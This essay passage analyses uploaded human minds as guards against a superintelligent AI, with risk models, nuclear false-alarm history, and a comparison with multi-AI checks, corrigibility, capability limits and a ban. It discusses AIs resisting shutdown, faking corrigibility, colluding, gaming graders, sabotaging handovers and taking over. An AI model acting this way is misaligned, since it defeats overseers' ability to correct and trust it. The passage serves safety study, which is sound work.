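The remaining danger is that people take more risks because they feel protected. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, and uploads would stop half of those failures, cutting the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent. If the government then feels safe enough to give the AI control of the air defences, and this raises the chance of failure to 3 per cent, the uploads would still leave a risk of 1.5 per cent. That is higher than the 1 per cent the country would have faced with no uploads and a more cautious government.

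In an earlier version of the simulation, Ghaffarzadegan found that with infiltration, security improved at first but fell before it reached the desired level. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made infiltration worse because the managers' ability to supervise them stayed the same. Shirking wasted effort and added to the damage. Excessive confidence did not directly cause a decline, but it left the system easy for an infiltrator to upset.

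These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise fail independently, two would stop 84 per cent of attacks, four would stop 76 per cent, and six would stop none. Bunn also tried a version in which each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. Five guards would then stop about 92 per cent of attacks, and adding more would lower that figure only gradually.

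Bunn concludes that Sagan gave a warning but did not show that more guards make nuclear plants less safe, and notes that no public data could settle the question. A larger force may also perform better. Guards who are sure they will lose may run away, and a large team can require two people for every critical task. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers but would hardly matter among twenty. This last point applies to uploads only if they come from different people.

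### Could a check keep the peace?

Mutual danger can also discourage attack. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but Schelling argued that this balance was stable only if neither could destroy the other's ability to strike back. A gunfighter has a strong reason to shoot first if the first shot ends the fight, but much less reason if both gunfighters know that whoever is hit will live long enough to shoot back accurately. In Schelling's model, when the chance of achieving surprise falls from 100 to 20 per cent, the level of suspicion needed to start a war rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

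Uploads could deter a drifted AI if enough of them would survive its first attack and could still shut it down. An AI that already gets most of what it wants might keep serving people rather than accept even a 20 per cent risk of permanent shutdown. But an AI whose goals conflicted completely with its work might accept a much higher risk.

In the arrangement Jervis considers best, a state can survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down. Its strength then protects it without giving it much ability to threaten others. For the uploads, this might mean a secure power supply and a veto over certain actions, rather than a button that could destroy the AI at any moment.

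Constitutions with separated powers work partly by limiting what each branch can do. A court can block a president's order but can't command the army, so the president has less to fear from a strong court than from a rival general. Similarly, uploads that could veto an aligned AI's decisions but couldn't govern would threaten it less than uploads waiting to take its place. But the comparison is limited, because presidents and judges have roughly equal abilities and live under the same laws, whereas an AI might become ten times more capable between one ruling and the next.

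An aligned AI could have its own reasons to want a check. It can't prove its goals by describing them, because a drifted AI would say the same things. If independent uploads can test its claims and undo its decisions, people can safely trust it with more work, and it is less likely to be shut down over a misunderstanding. Schelling gives the analogy of two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business together.

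Even an AI with goals of its own might accept limits on its power to avoid a war. In the bargaining example, it could hand over enough chip factories before its upgrade to leave the uploads with a 30 per cent chance of winning a later war, instead of 10 per cent. The uploads could then get up to 45 from a later bargain, more than the 35 they expect from fighting now. The AI would get at least 55, compared with 35 from a war now. Similarly, Fearon notes that European states that had taken territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains.

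The transfer would have to be hard for the AI to reverse, and the uploads would have to be able to run the factories without its help. A deceptive AI might offer factories it had already sabotaged. If the AI kept improving, the uploads' chance of winning would start to fall again, so the AI would have to keep giving up power to stop them from preferring an early fight.

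## When would the hedge lower total risk, and which designs help?

Uploads that sometimes stop a failing AI could still leave people less safe, if they also cause disasters while the AI is working properly. A simple model compares the two effects. Let p be the chance that the AI fails disastrously, d the chance that the uploads then prevent the disaster, and h the chance that they cause one when the AI is sound. Without uploads the total risk is p. With them it is

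p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

so the hedge lowers the total only if

h < dp / (1 − p)

If p is 5 per cent and d is 20 per cent, h must stay below about 1.05 per cent. If p is 1 per cent and d is unchanged, h must stay below about 0.2 per cent. Uploads would therefore need to be more trustworthy in a country that had aligned its AI well than in one that had aligned it badly, because they would have fewer disasters to prevent.

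No one knows any of these values, but we can still use the model to check whether someone's opinions are consistent. For example, someone who puts both p and the chance of the uploads starting a war or a coup at 1 per cent should want the hedge only if they expect it to stop more than 99 per cent of failures.

Armed forces with nuclear weapons face a similar trade-off. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a blog post, quotes Scott Sagan's account, in which the weapons must always work when leaders order their use and must never go off by accident or without permission. For uploads, "always" means a high d and "never" means a low h. A lock that stops a rogue guard can also slow down a loyal one, so many designs improve one number but worsen the other.

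### What the model leaves out

The value of d must be the chance of success once the AI has failed, so it must account for any common cause that also disables the uploads. The value of d also depends on how capable the AI is. Bunn makes a similar point about nuclear plants, where guards who can reliably beat three attackers may be hopeless against ten. Regulators therefore specify the number and skills of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and mock attackers test the guards using weapons like those in laser tag. Operators could similarly test uploads against AI systems of known ability. But guards know when such a test is happening, and nobody could safely ask a superintelligence to play the attacker.

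The model also treats the future as a single event. Suppose the AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year and d is 20 per cent. The hedge then lowers total risk only if the uploads cause a disaster in no more than about one in 5,000 of the years when the AI is sound. If better testing halves the AI's yearly risk every decade, the limit after thirty years is one in 40,000. Uploads that lowered total risk at first could therefore raise it later, even if they hadn't changed.

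The acceptable value of h depends on how bad each kind of takeover would be. If a takeover by uploads would be half as bad as one by the AI, people could accept an h twice as high.

A failed defence might also make the AI's takeover worse. With d at 20 per cent, the uploads lose 80 per cent of the time. If the fighting makes those takeovers 25 per cent worse, perhaps because the AI destroys cities it would otherwise have left alone, the expected loss is the same as it would have been without uploads (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the hedge achieves nothing even if h is zero.

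### False alarms

Loyal uploads could cause a disaster by acting on a false alarm. Suppose the AI fails in one year out of 1,000, and the uploads catch 90 per cent of failures but wrongly suspect the AI in 1 per cent of sound years. Over 100,000 years they would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct.

With that failure rate and d at 20 per cent, the hedge would do more harm than good if more than about one false alarm in fifty ended in disaster. The uploads can therefore be suspicious quite often, as long as they rarely take drastic action. They could also wait for a second check before acting. If that check is equally accurate and its errors are independent, 81 correct alarms and about 10 false ones would pass both checks, so an alarm that passed both would be right 89 per cent of the time.

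The American missile warning system relied on a check of this kind. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, while radars tracked the missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 signals between January 1979 and June 1980 that might have meant a threat to North America. Duty officers dismissed nearly all of them in a first conference. Four incidents went to a second conference with more senior people, and no incident had ever reached the third, which would have included the president.

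One of the four happened on 9 November 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) explained to President Carter how officers had recognised the error. The screens showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and a conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

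That may have been barely fast enough. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense. In his account, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute from calling the president when he learned that other systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president wasn't aboard.

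In June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon doubted the attack warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Three days later it reproduced the error while looking for the cause, and the crews started their engines again.

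On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported five American launches, probably because clouds had reflected sunlight into its sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who had to judge the warning, decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The Soviet Union apparently started watching the missile fields from a second angle the following year.

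In each case, people could check the warning against equipment that didn't share the fault. Uploads would need similar equipment, such as fuel gauges that the AI has never controlled. Petrov also doubted his warning because it showed only five missiles, and a nuclear attack has to be huge to succeed. Uploads couldn't dismiss a warning for being small, because an AI might start a takeover with a few false maintenance entries.

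Political calm may also have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that tensions were low in November 1979, so officers were sceptical from the start. Sagan argues that a false alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have ended worse. Uploads whose only job is to suspect an AI might never have a calm period, so they might be less likely to doubt a false alarm.

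### Power to refuse or power to attack

A false alarm does much less harm if the uploads can only withhold permission. If they wrongly suspect the AI and block a new data centre for a week, it opens a week late. If they could instead cut off the AI's electricity, the same mistake might shut down hospitals, and an aligned AI might fight back against what looked like a coup. But uploads that can only withhold permission can't stop a takeover that doesn't need it.

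The table compares three designs, using invented values of d and h:

| Design | d | h | Total risk if p is 5% | Total risk if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uploads | | | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Uploads that can only refuse | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Uploads that can attack at once | 30% | 2% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Uploads that can attack after separate checks | 20% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

The uploads that can attack at once stop the most failures but leave people worse off at both values of p. With separate checks, the power to attack is worthwhile if p is 5 per cent but not if it is 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, even uploads that can only refuse barely break even. Other values would rank the designs differently, but when failures are rare, a small reduction in h can be worth more than a large increase in d.

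Uploads could have several levels of response, like the American conferences. Any upload could request a second gauge reading. A larger group could freeze all access codes for a day. A shutdown would require strong evidence from separate sources and human approval.

Each step should be easy to reverse and should stop when the reason for it disappears. In June 1980 an officer called the second conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically started preparations to launch an airborne command post in the Pacific, and the plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong.

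### Running uploads or stored ones

Stored uploads can't drift, plot, suffer or provoke an AI by practising attacks, and they cost very little to keep. These are good reasons to keep most of the uploads in storage and wake them only in an emergency. But they can't notice an emergency while stored, so someone or something else has to send the signal to wake them.

An AI that had gone wrong would try to block that signal, so operators could instead have a separate computer wake the uploads whenever a regular "all is well" message failed to arrive. But then a broken cable could also wake them.

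In 1980, NORAD constantly checked its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros, which made the test messages look like real warnings. Engineers later gave the test message a different format, with no place for a number of missiles. A signal that checks on stored uploads should likewise be impossible to mistake for an order to attack.

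The Soviet "Perimeter" system gave a few people in a deep bunker authority to act if atomic bombs were exploding and nobody could reach the country's leaders. They could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Uploads that woke with similar authority would have to make the most dangerous decision when they knew least. It would be safer if they could only investigate at first. At 1,000 times human speed, they could spend a subjective year catching up on events in less than nine hours.

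Nine hours is too long if a takeover lasts forty minutes. A reasonable compromise would be to run a small team that can refuse and raise alarms, and to keep a larger reserve in storage. If the signal reached the reserve in only half of all failures, and the reserve succeeded 40 per cent of the time once awake, its d would be 20 per cent.

### How many lineages, and for how long?

Several lineages are safer than one only if the rules prevent a single disloyal lineage from acting alone. Bunn notes that Russian guards apply a three-person rule to nuclear weapons. Suppose there are ten lineages, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of being disloyal. There is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one is disloyal, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance that at least three are.

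Requiring more lineages to agree isn't always safer, because lineages that refuse to act can also cause a disaster. If a shutdown needed all ten lineages to agree, an AI with an independent 20 per cent chance of winning over each one could block it about 89 per cent of the time. If any three could order the shutdown, the AI would have to win over at least eight to block it, and would almost never succeed. That second estimate is too optimistic if the lineages share the same training or see the same false evidence.

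Fixed terms would address the danger that uploads keep their power after the hedge stops being useful. Their authority could expire after five years, along with their access codes, unless people voted to renew it. Ending an upload's term would remove only its power, whereas resetting it to a saved state erases what it has learned.

Uploads near the end of a term might be tempted to seize power while they still could, or to find a crisis that only they could handle. Replacing a fifth of them each year would give the group less reason to act together at a deadline. A hostile AI could wait for the last term to end, so people would need a better reason for ending the hedge than several years without trouble.

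### Joint inspection teams

The joint teams that Shulman proposed for inspecting rival states could also watch an AI. Their members would share sensor feeds and send only short, public messages. Each member would have a separate way of alerting the world, so the rest of the team couldn't silence it. A team with lineages from several countries might reassure neighbours that the uploads were not a secret weapon.

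Some of these arrangements would work less well against a superintelligence. If the AI controls the sensors, everyone on the team sees the same false picture. Separate alarms make it harder to suppress a warning but also produce more false alarms. If five lineages each independently raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the years when nothing is wrong, about 5 per cent of those years will have at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore trigger an inspection by humans rather than a shutdown.

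Short messages also limit what the team can report. A team that could send one yes or no each day could reveal at most 365 bits a year, about 45 letters stored as ordinary text. That limit would protect secrets very well, but the team couldn't explain a subtle pattern in a million log entries. It might do better to name one place for outsiders to check.

Shulman thinks these methods could eventually join many lineages into a single world authority. That authority could stop lineages from making risky changes to their own minds to compete. But if it had bad values, the result would be a disaster, and no outside power could correct the authority.

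### Who commands the uploads?

According to Feaver (2025) in *Right or Wrong*, research on civilians and armies is mainly about how a society can have a force strong enough to protect it and obedient enough not to threaten it. Many rulers try to solve this problem by setting up a second force, such as a presidential guard, outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing.

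*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data from many countries and sixteen case studies to examine counterbalancing (dividing armed power among rival forces). Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. A second team of uploads would therefore need its own commanders and something to lose in a coup, and another 10,000 copies of the same person would add little.

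Counterbalancing also has risks. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), about De Bruin's later book, warns that it can breed resentment and provoke new coup attempts, and that an attempted coup is more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing doesn't deter soldiers from trying to seize power. Having two teams of uploads might make a successful takeover less likely but a battle between the teams more likely, and at 1,000 times human speed the battle could start before any minister heard of a dispute. Creating both teams at the outset would probably be better than adding a rival once the first had become powerful.

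Civilians would also know much less about the AI than the uploads did. If the uploads asked for control of the power stations, saying the AI was becoming dangerous, a minister might not be able to tell an honest warning from an excuse to take power. Refusing could leave the country exposed to the AI, but agreeing could give the uploads what they needed for a coup. The government would need its own inspectors, and could ask uploads from a different lineage to argue against the request.

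Civilian approval and waking people up both take time, so officials could approve a few limited actions in advance, such as isolating one data centre for 24 hours, and require a vote for anything longer. But a vote would offer no protection if the AI already controlled the government. Letting a court or parliamentary committee approve a shutdown too could reduce that danger, though it would also give disloyal uploads more people to deceive.

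### Whom should people upload first?

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) expect the first person uploaded to become superintelligent. They compare choosing that person to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves", and reject a popular election in favour of a process more like selecting astronauts.

Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65 from many cultures. Feygin and colleagues exclude people with convictions for violent crime, significant brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses. They also exclude the researchers and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Applicants would take a series of personality tests, which the researchers would make rather tedious to discourage people with little interest. The finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project's resources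 allowed.

Much of this selection process would suit a guard. It makes sense to prefer people who care about everyone's welfare and little about power, and to live with candidates, because it is harder to keep up an act for months than for an interview. But long and tedious tests would not discourage someone who badly wanted power. The exclusions are also crude, because they treat bipolar disorder like antisocial personality disorder without any evidence that people with bipolar disorder would be less trustworthy.

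Feygin and colleagues also want someone averse to conflict, which could be a serious weakness in a guard. A guard may have to accuse a popular AI in front of a government that depends on it. A better candidate might be a safety inspector who once closed a profitable factory despite threats, and who another time publicly admitted closing one by mistake.

One design is to upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at the same time, if possible, in case one of them goes wrong. They would understand the job, but might have read the same papers and share the same blind spots. A team that also included auditors, judges and power engineers would probably be safer.

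No selection process would be completely reliable. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that it is a common error to think background checks solve the problem of disloyal insiders. Foreign intelligence agencies have obtained secrets from people inside the American nuclear weapons laboratories. If 3 per cent of candidates were dangerous, and screening rejected 80 per cent of the dangerous candidates and 10 per cent of the safe ones, about 0.7 per cent of those who passed would still be dangerous.

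If one of those people supplied every upload, and a dangerous lineage always caused a disaster, h would be at least 0.7 per cent. That would be two-thirds of the 1.05 per cent limit for an AI with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and more than three times the limit for an AI with a 1 per cent chance. Good screening therefore can't replace limits on what one lineage can do. Bunn notes that pressure to hire guards quickly can lead to weaker background checks and less training, and a rush to have uploads ready before superintelligence could weaken screening in the same way.

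### The moral cost

These safeguards would affect people who might be able to suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making such minds safe conflicts with treating them well. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then tests and modifies her until she seems aligned. They list ten ways this would probably wrong her.

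Seven of the ten wrongs apply to uploads acting as guards. Deleting a copy at a reset could be wrongful destruction. Staged tests require deception and constant surveillance, since operators want to know what an upload does when it thinks it is free. Keeping it off public networks is confinement, banning upgrades stunts its abilities, and denying it a vote gives it no say in the laws it lives under. It may also have to work without fair pay. The other three wrongs are creating a mind merely to use it, making it suffer, and brainwashing it.

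A copy of a decent volunteer might avoid some of this. Emma needs millions of subjective years of adjustment before she can think coherently, and more before her values satisfy the company. An upload would start with the volunteer's values, so operators would have less reason to brainwash it. But the first uploads would probably not work properly, and someone might wake up confused or in pain while engineers looked for the fault.

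Defenders of the hedge could say that these wrongs are a lesser evil than losing everyone to a rogue AI. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such arguments, because people have often used the good of their own group to excuse atrocities against another. They also don't accept that Emma's makers could claim self-defence for destroying her, because the makers knowingly created the danger.

The hedge can also do more harm than good. If p is 5 per cent and d is 20 per cent, the uploads have a 1 per cent chance of ever preventing a disaster. With eight billion people at risk, that is an expected 80 million lives saved. But resetting 10,000 guards every hour would delete about 88 million copies a year. If each deletion were as bad as a death, the deletions would outweigh the expected benefit within a year, even before counting any disasters the uploads caused. People who also count future generations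 would estimate a much larger benefit, and people who think nobody dies in a reset would estimate much less harm.

Doubts about whether uploads are conscious don't remove the moral problem of deleting them. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that an emulation like Emma has interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1 per cent, the expected harm of 88 million deletions would equal that of 880,000 human deaths.

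Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give the consent that might make it acceptable. She can't agree to the process that forms her before it has formed her, and she can't be well informed if her makers have to deceive her. Even if she agrees at one stage, later changes to her mind might undo that agreement.

A human volunteer could avoid the first of these difficulties by consenting before the scan. Volunteers could also agree to some deception in advance, as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo without knowing it. But Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload must honour a contract it had no part in signing. The upload would remember signing, so its position differs from a stranger's. Still, waking up as a guard might be much worse than the volunteer had imagined, and people usually have a right to leave a job they have come to hate.

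The upload would therefore need a real chance to refuse after waking. Suppose that one fresh copy in a hundred refuses, and the operators delete it and start another from the same file. Everyone on the resulting team would have agreed, but their agreement would mean little because the operators would have deleted every copy that refused. Copies that refuse need an acceptable alternative, such as a slow and comfortable retirement. With hourly resets, that would mean finding room for almost 900,000 retired copies a year.

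Longer shifts, fewer running copies, and keeping most of the uploads in storage would make this easier. Uploads with less power would also need less testing and confinement. These changes could reduce d, because the guards would be fewer and less thoroughly tested. They might also reduce h, because guards who had freely agreed to the work and could quit would have less reason to turn against the people they protect.

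## Do other safeguards do the same job at lower cost?

Every cheaper safeguard that works makes uploads harder to justify, because it leaves them fewer disasters to prevent. In the earlier example, where the AI had a 5 per cent chance of failing and uploads stopped 20 per cent of its failures, uploads reduced the overall risk only if their own chance of causing a disaster was below about 1.05 per cent. If a second AI already stops half the failures, that limit falls to about 0.51 per cent. If the remaining failures are also harder to stop, and uploads would stop only 10 per cent of them, it falls to 0.26 per cent.

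Nobody seems to have compared uploads with their rivals in this way, so the judgements in the table are inferences.

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Least useful against | Could fail along with the AI if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several AIs checking one another | Subversion of one AI | Honest mistakes | They learned from the same data or graders | Extra computing |
| An AI that accepts correction | Honest mistakes | Subversion | Its training taught it only to seem correctable | Slow decisions |
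| A limit on AI's lead over people | Failures that need a large lead | Subversion | The AI hides its ability from testers | Lost benefits, and all developers must comply |
| Enhanced people and better institutions | Subversion | Fast takeovers | Their AI tools share its faults | Staff and access, or decades of research |
| Not building superintelligence | All four, while the ban holds | A secret project | There is no superintelligence to fail with | Lost benefits |
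| Uploads | Bad goals and drift | Honest mistakes | The AI built them | Computing, and harm to the uploads |

### Several AIs that check one another

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that before governments give AI much power, they could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to all agree on the plan. Human and AI investigators would check that the models weren't colluding. The aim is to stop a company or government from building an AI that serves only its builder.

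This would make subversion much harder, because an insider at one company would also have to reach the other two. If each AI had an independent 2 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, the chance that all three had one would be about eight in a million. But if all three companies bought training data from one supplier, and there was a 0.5 per cent chance that someone had tampered with the data, the risk would be more than 600 times as high.

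Three AIs would do less to prevent an honest mistake about an aquifer, since models from different companies often make the same errors. The three AIs might also have different bad goals and agree to share power. OpenAI agents coordinated without permission in July 2026, so collusion is not purely theoretical, though those agents all came from one company.

The main advantage of AI checkers is that they could be as fast and capable as the AI they check, while uploads probably couldn't be. Companies are building them anyway, so the added downsides are mostly the computing they use and the good plans they block. If each of three checkers wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good plans, independently of the others, requiring all three to approve a plan would block about 27 per cent of the good ones.

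### An AI that accepts correction

Developers could instead try to build a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people stop it, retrain it or reverse its decisions even when it disagrees. Biological humans would keep the final say, and nobody would need to scan a brain.

An off switch that an AI won't resist is hard to build because an AI with almost any goal will achieve less of it once someone switches it off. One idea is to reward the AI as much for accepting a shutdown as it would have been rewarded for carrying on. It then has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in the next AI it designs.

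A corrigible AI would be very useful if it made an honest mistake, because it would report the problem and help undo the damage. But it would offer little protection against subversion, since it would accept corrections from whoever controlled it, including a general planning a coup. An AI that was never aligned might only pretend to be corrigible. The same training would produce both an AI's goals and its willingness to accept correction, so one fault in that training could ruin both.

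The speed of human review is also a problem. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At 500 times human speed, an AI would wait about 16 subjective months for a committee that took one day to decide. If the AI made 10,000 important decisions a day and the committee could examine 50, a bad decision would have a 1 in 200 chance of being reviewed. People could let the AI act first and correct it later, but only where the damage was reversible.

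A committee of uploads running at 1,000 times human speed could do a day's deliberation in 86 seconds, which would be 12 subjective hours for the AI. So uploads would work well with an AI that really was corrigible.

### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

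According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit would be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen if one exceeded it.

OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. The logarithm of its perplexity is

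L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. OpenAI calculates it on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains.

A small improvement in prediction can go with a large change in what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a prediction loss, L, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If L uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics gave it about 47 per cent.

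Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using this measure as a limit.

The first is that perplexity reflects only what a model gains while learning to predict text, not what it gains later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples include GPT-4.5 and o3, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 predicted text about as well as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher.

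Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make the number worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on prediction alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment, as there is evidence that it can teach models to please their graders. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

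*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how to cheat such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, AI could very quickly become as capable as it would have been without the limit. Guards who had kept pace with the limited AI might suddenly be far behind. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and would like it to cover the buildup of unused methods too.

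A limit that worked would make every kind of human check easier. In the earlier example of a 40-step takeover, guards with a 0.1 per cent chance of recognising each step detected about 4 per cent of attempts. If a smaller lead raised that chance to 2 per cent, they would detect about 55 per cent. Ordinary inspectors might then be good enough, and uploads would add less. But even a modest lead could be enough for a subverted AI to help a few people seize power.

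OpenAI's principle that limits can loosen as human abilities grow could also cancel out the benefit of uploads. If companies counted uploads as people, they could use a fast and capable team of them to justify a more capable AI. The gap between uploads and AI might then stay the same while biological humans fell further behind both.

### Better humans and better institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that people shouldn't attempt to align AI at their present level of ability, according to a footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. They would rather enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading, before building a superintelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

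Biological enhancement would avoid several dangers of uploads, because nobody could steal a copy of an enhanced person, run 10,000 copies or reset one who had doubts. But in the same discussion, one reader estimated that producing much smarter people by selecting embryos over several generations would take a century or two, and expected that they would still think a million times slower than machines. Enhanced people might understand the AI's plans better than anyone does today but still learn of a takeover only after it had happened.

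Institutions can improve sooner than people can be uploaded. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it has begun to measure how well people oversee its AI agents. It plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include this kind of access and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

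Evaluators like these could catch problems that uploads in a guarded data centre might miss. They could talk to a worried engineer, find out who had changed a grader, and ask why a change had skipped the usual review. They are also ordinary people who go home in the evening, and courts and employers already know how to deal with them if they abuse their position. They cost very little compared with scanning a brain.

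Aguirre would also give people "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would never combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence. Such tools could summarise a million log entries for an inspector, or help people govern more powerful AI. But an inspector who relied on a tool from the same developer might end up with the same blind spots as the main AI. Even with good tools, people need time to read and discuss the results, so they can't stop a forty-minute takeover unless the equipment forces the AI to wait. Mechanical delays would therefore help human inspectors a lot, perhaps more than they would help uploads.

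### Not building it

Not building superintelligence would avoid the risk that it drifts or is subverted. Aguirre argues that governments should prevent anyone from building it, and thinks many of the dangers would remain even if AI were aligned, including concentration of power and war between countries that fear falling behind.

Aguirre proposes a public accounting of the computing power AI uses, with hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability for harm. More powerful systems would face stricter safety requirements. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make the specialised chips, partly with security features in the chips themselves. People might eventually build something more powerful, but only by deliberate choice and after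 learning how to do it safely.

MIRI has a similar aim. Its 2024 update calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from careless people. A reader asked why MIRI didn't put more effort into uploading instead. The reader ranked a moratorium first, uploads second and superintelligence made by machine learning last, because uploads would presumably think and act much more like people. But the reader also wanted some uploading research to start now, since a pause might be short or fragile and researchers should be ready to use it.

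Another participant agreed with the order but thought a moratorium was far better than uploads. They argued that even the nicest person, with enormous power and millions of subjective years, could destroy humanity by accident, for example through a physics experiment that went wrong. They also thought that getting uploads first might gain only a few years.

Another person partly agreed with the first reader, arguing that a vastly more capable mind should also be much better at avoiding such mistakes. If even that mind couldn't be safe, they said, aligning AI seemed hopeless too, and a temporary pause would only delay disaster. They suggested uploading several people and enhancing them together so that no one set of values could dominate. The reply was that humans remain fallible however clever they become, and that any pause should last until there was a global consensus to proceed.

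They were debating what people should build first, not whether to keep uploads after building an aligned AI. Still, someone who wants the hedge should explain why they wouldn't just delay the superintelligence. In the earlier comparison of designs, the best team of uploads reduced a 5 per cent risk to 4.3 per cent. If ten more years of testing halved that risk, the delay would be much more effective, and nobody would have to guard a data centre for a thousand subjective years.

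The usual answer is that a ban might not last. If the chance of someone breaking it were 2 per cent each year, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. People could use those years to develop uploads without an AI's help, which would make the uploads much more trustworthy as guards. A ban would also give up large benefits if superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. A ban isn't an alternative to the hedge for people who think those benefits can't wait, or once someone has built a superintelligence.

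### The case for handing over completely

All these safeguards try to keep humans able to overrule AI. Bentham's Bulldog, who proposes agreement between several AIs in a June 2026 guest post for Forethought, argues in the same essay that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The essay also argues that the AIs in charge should reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result.

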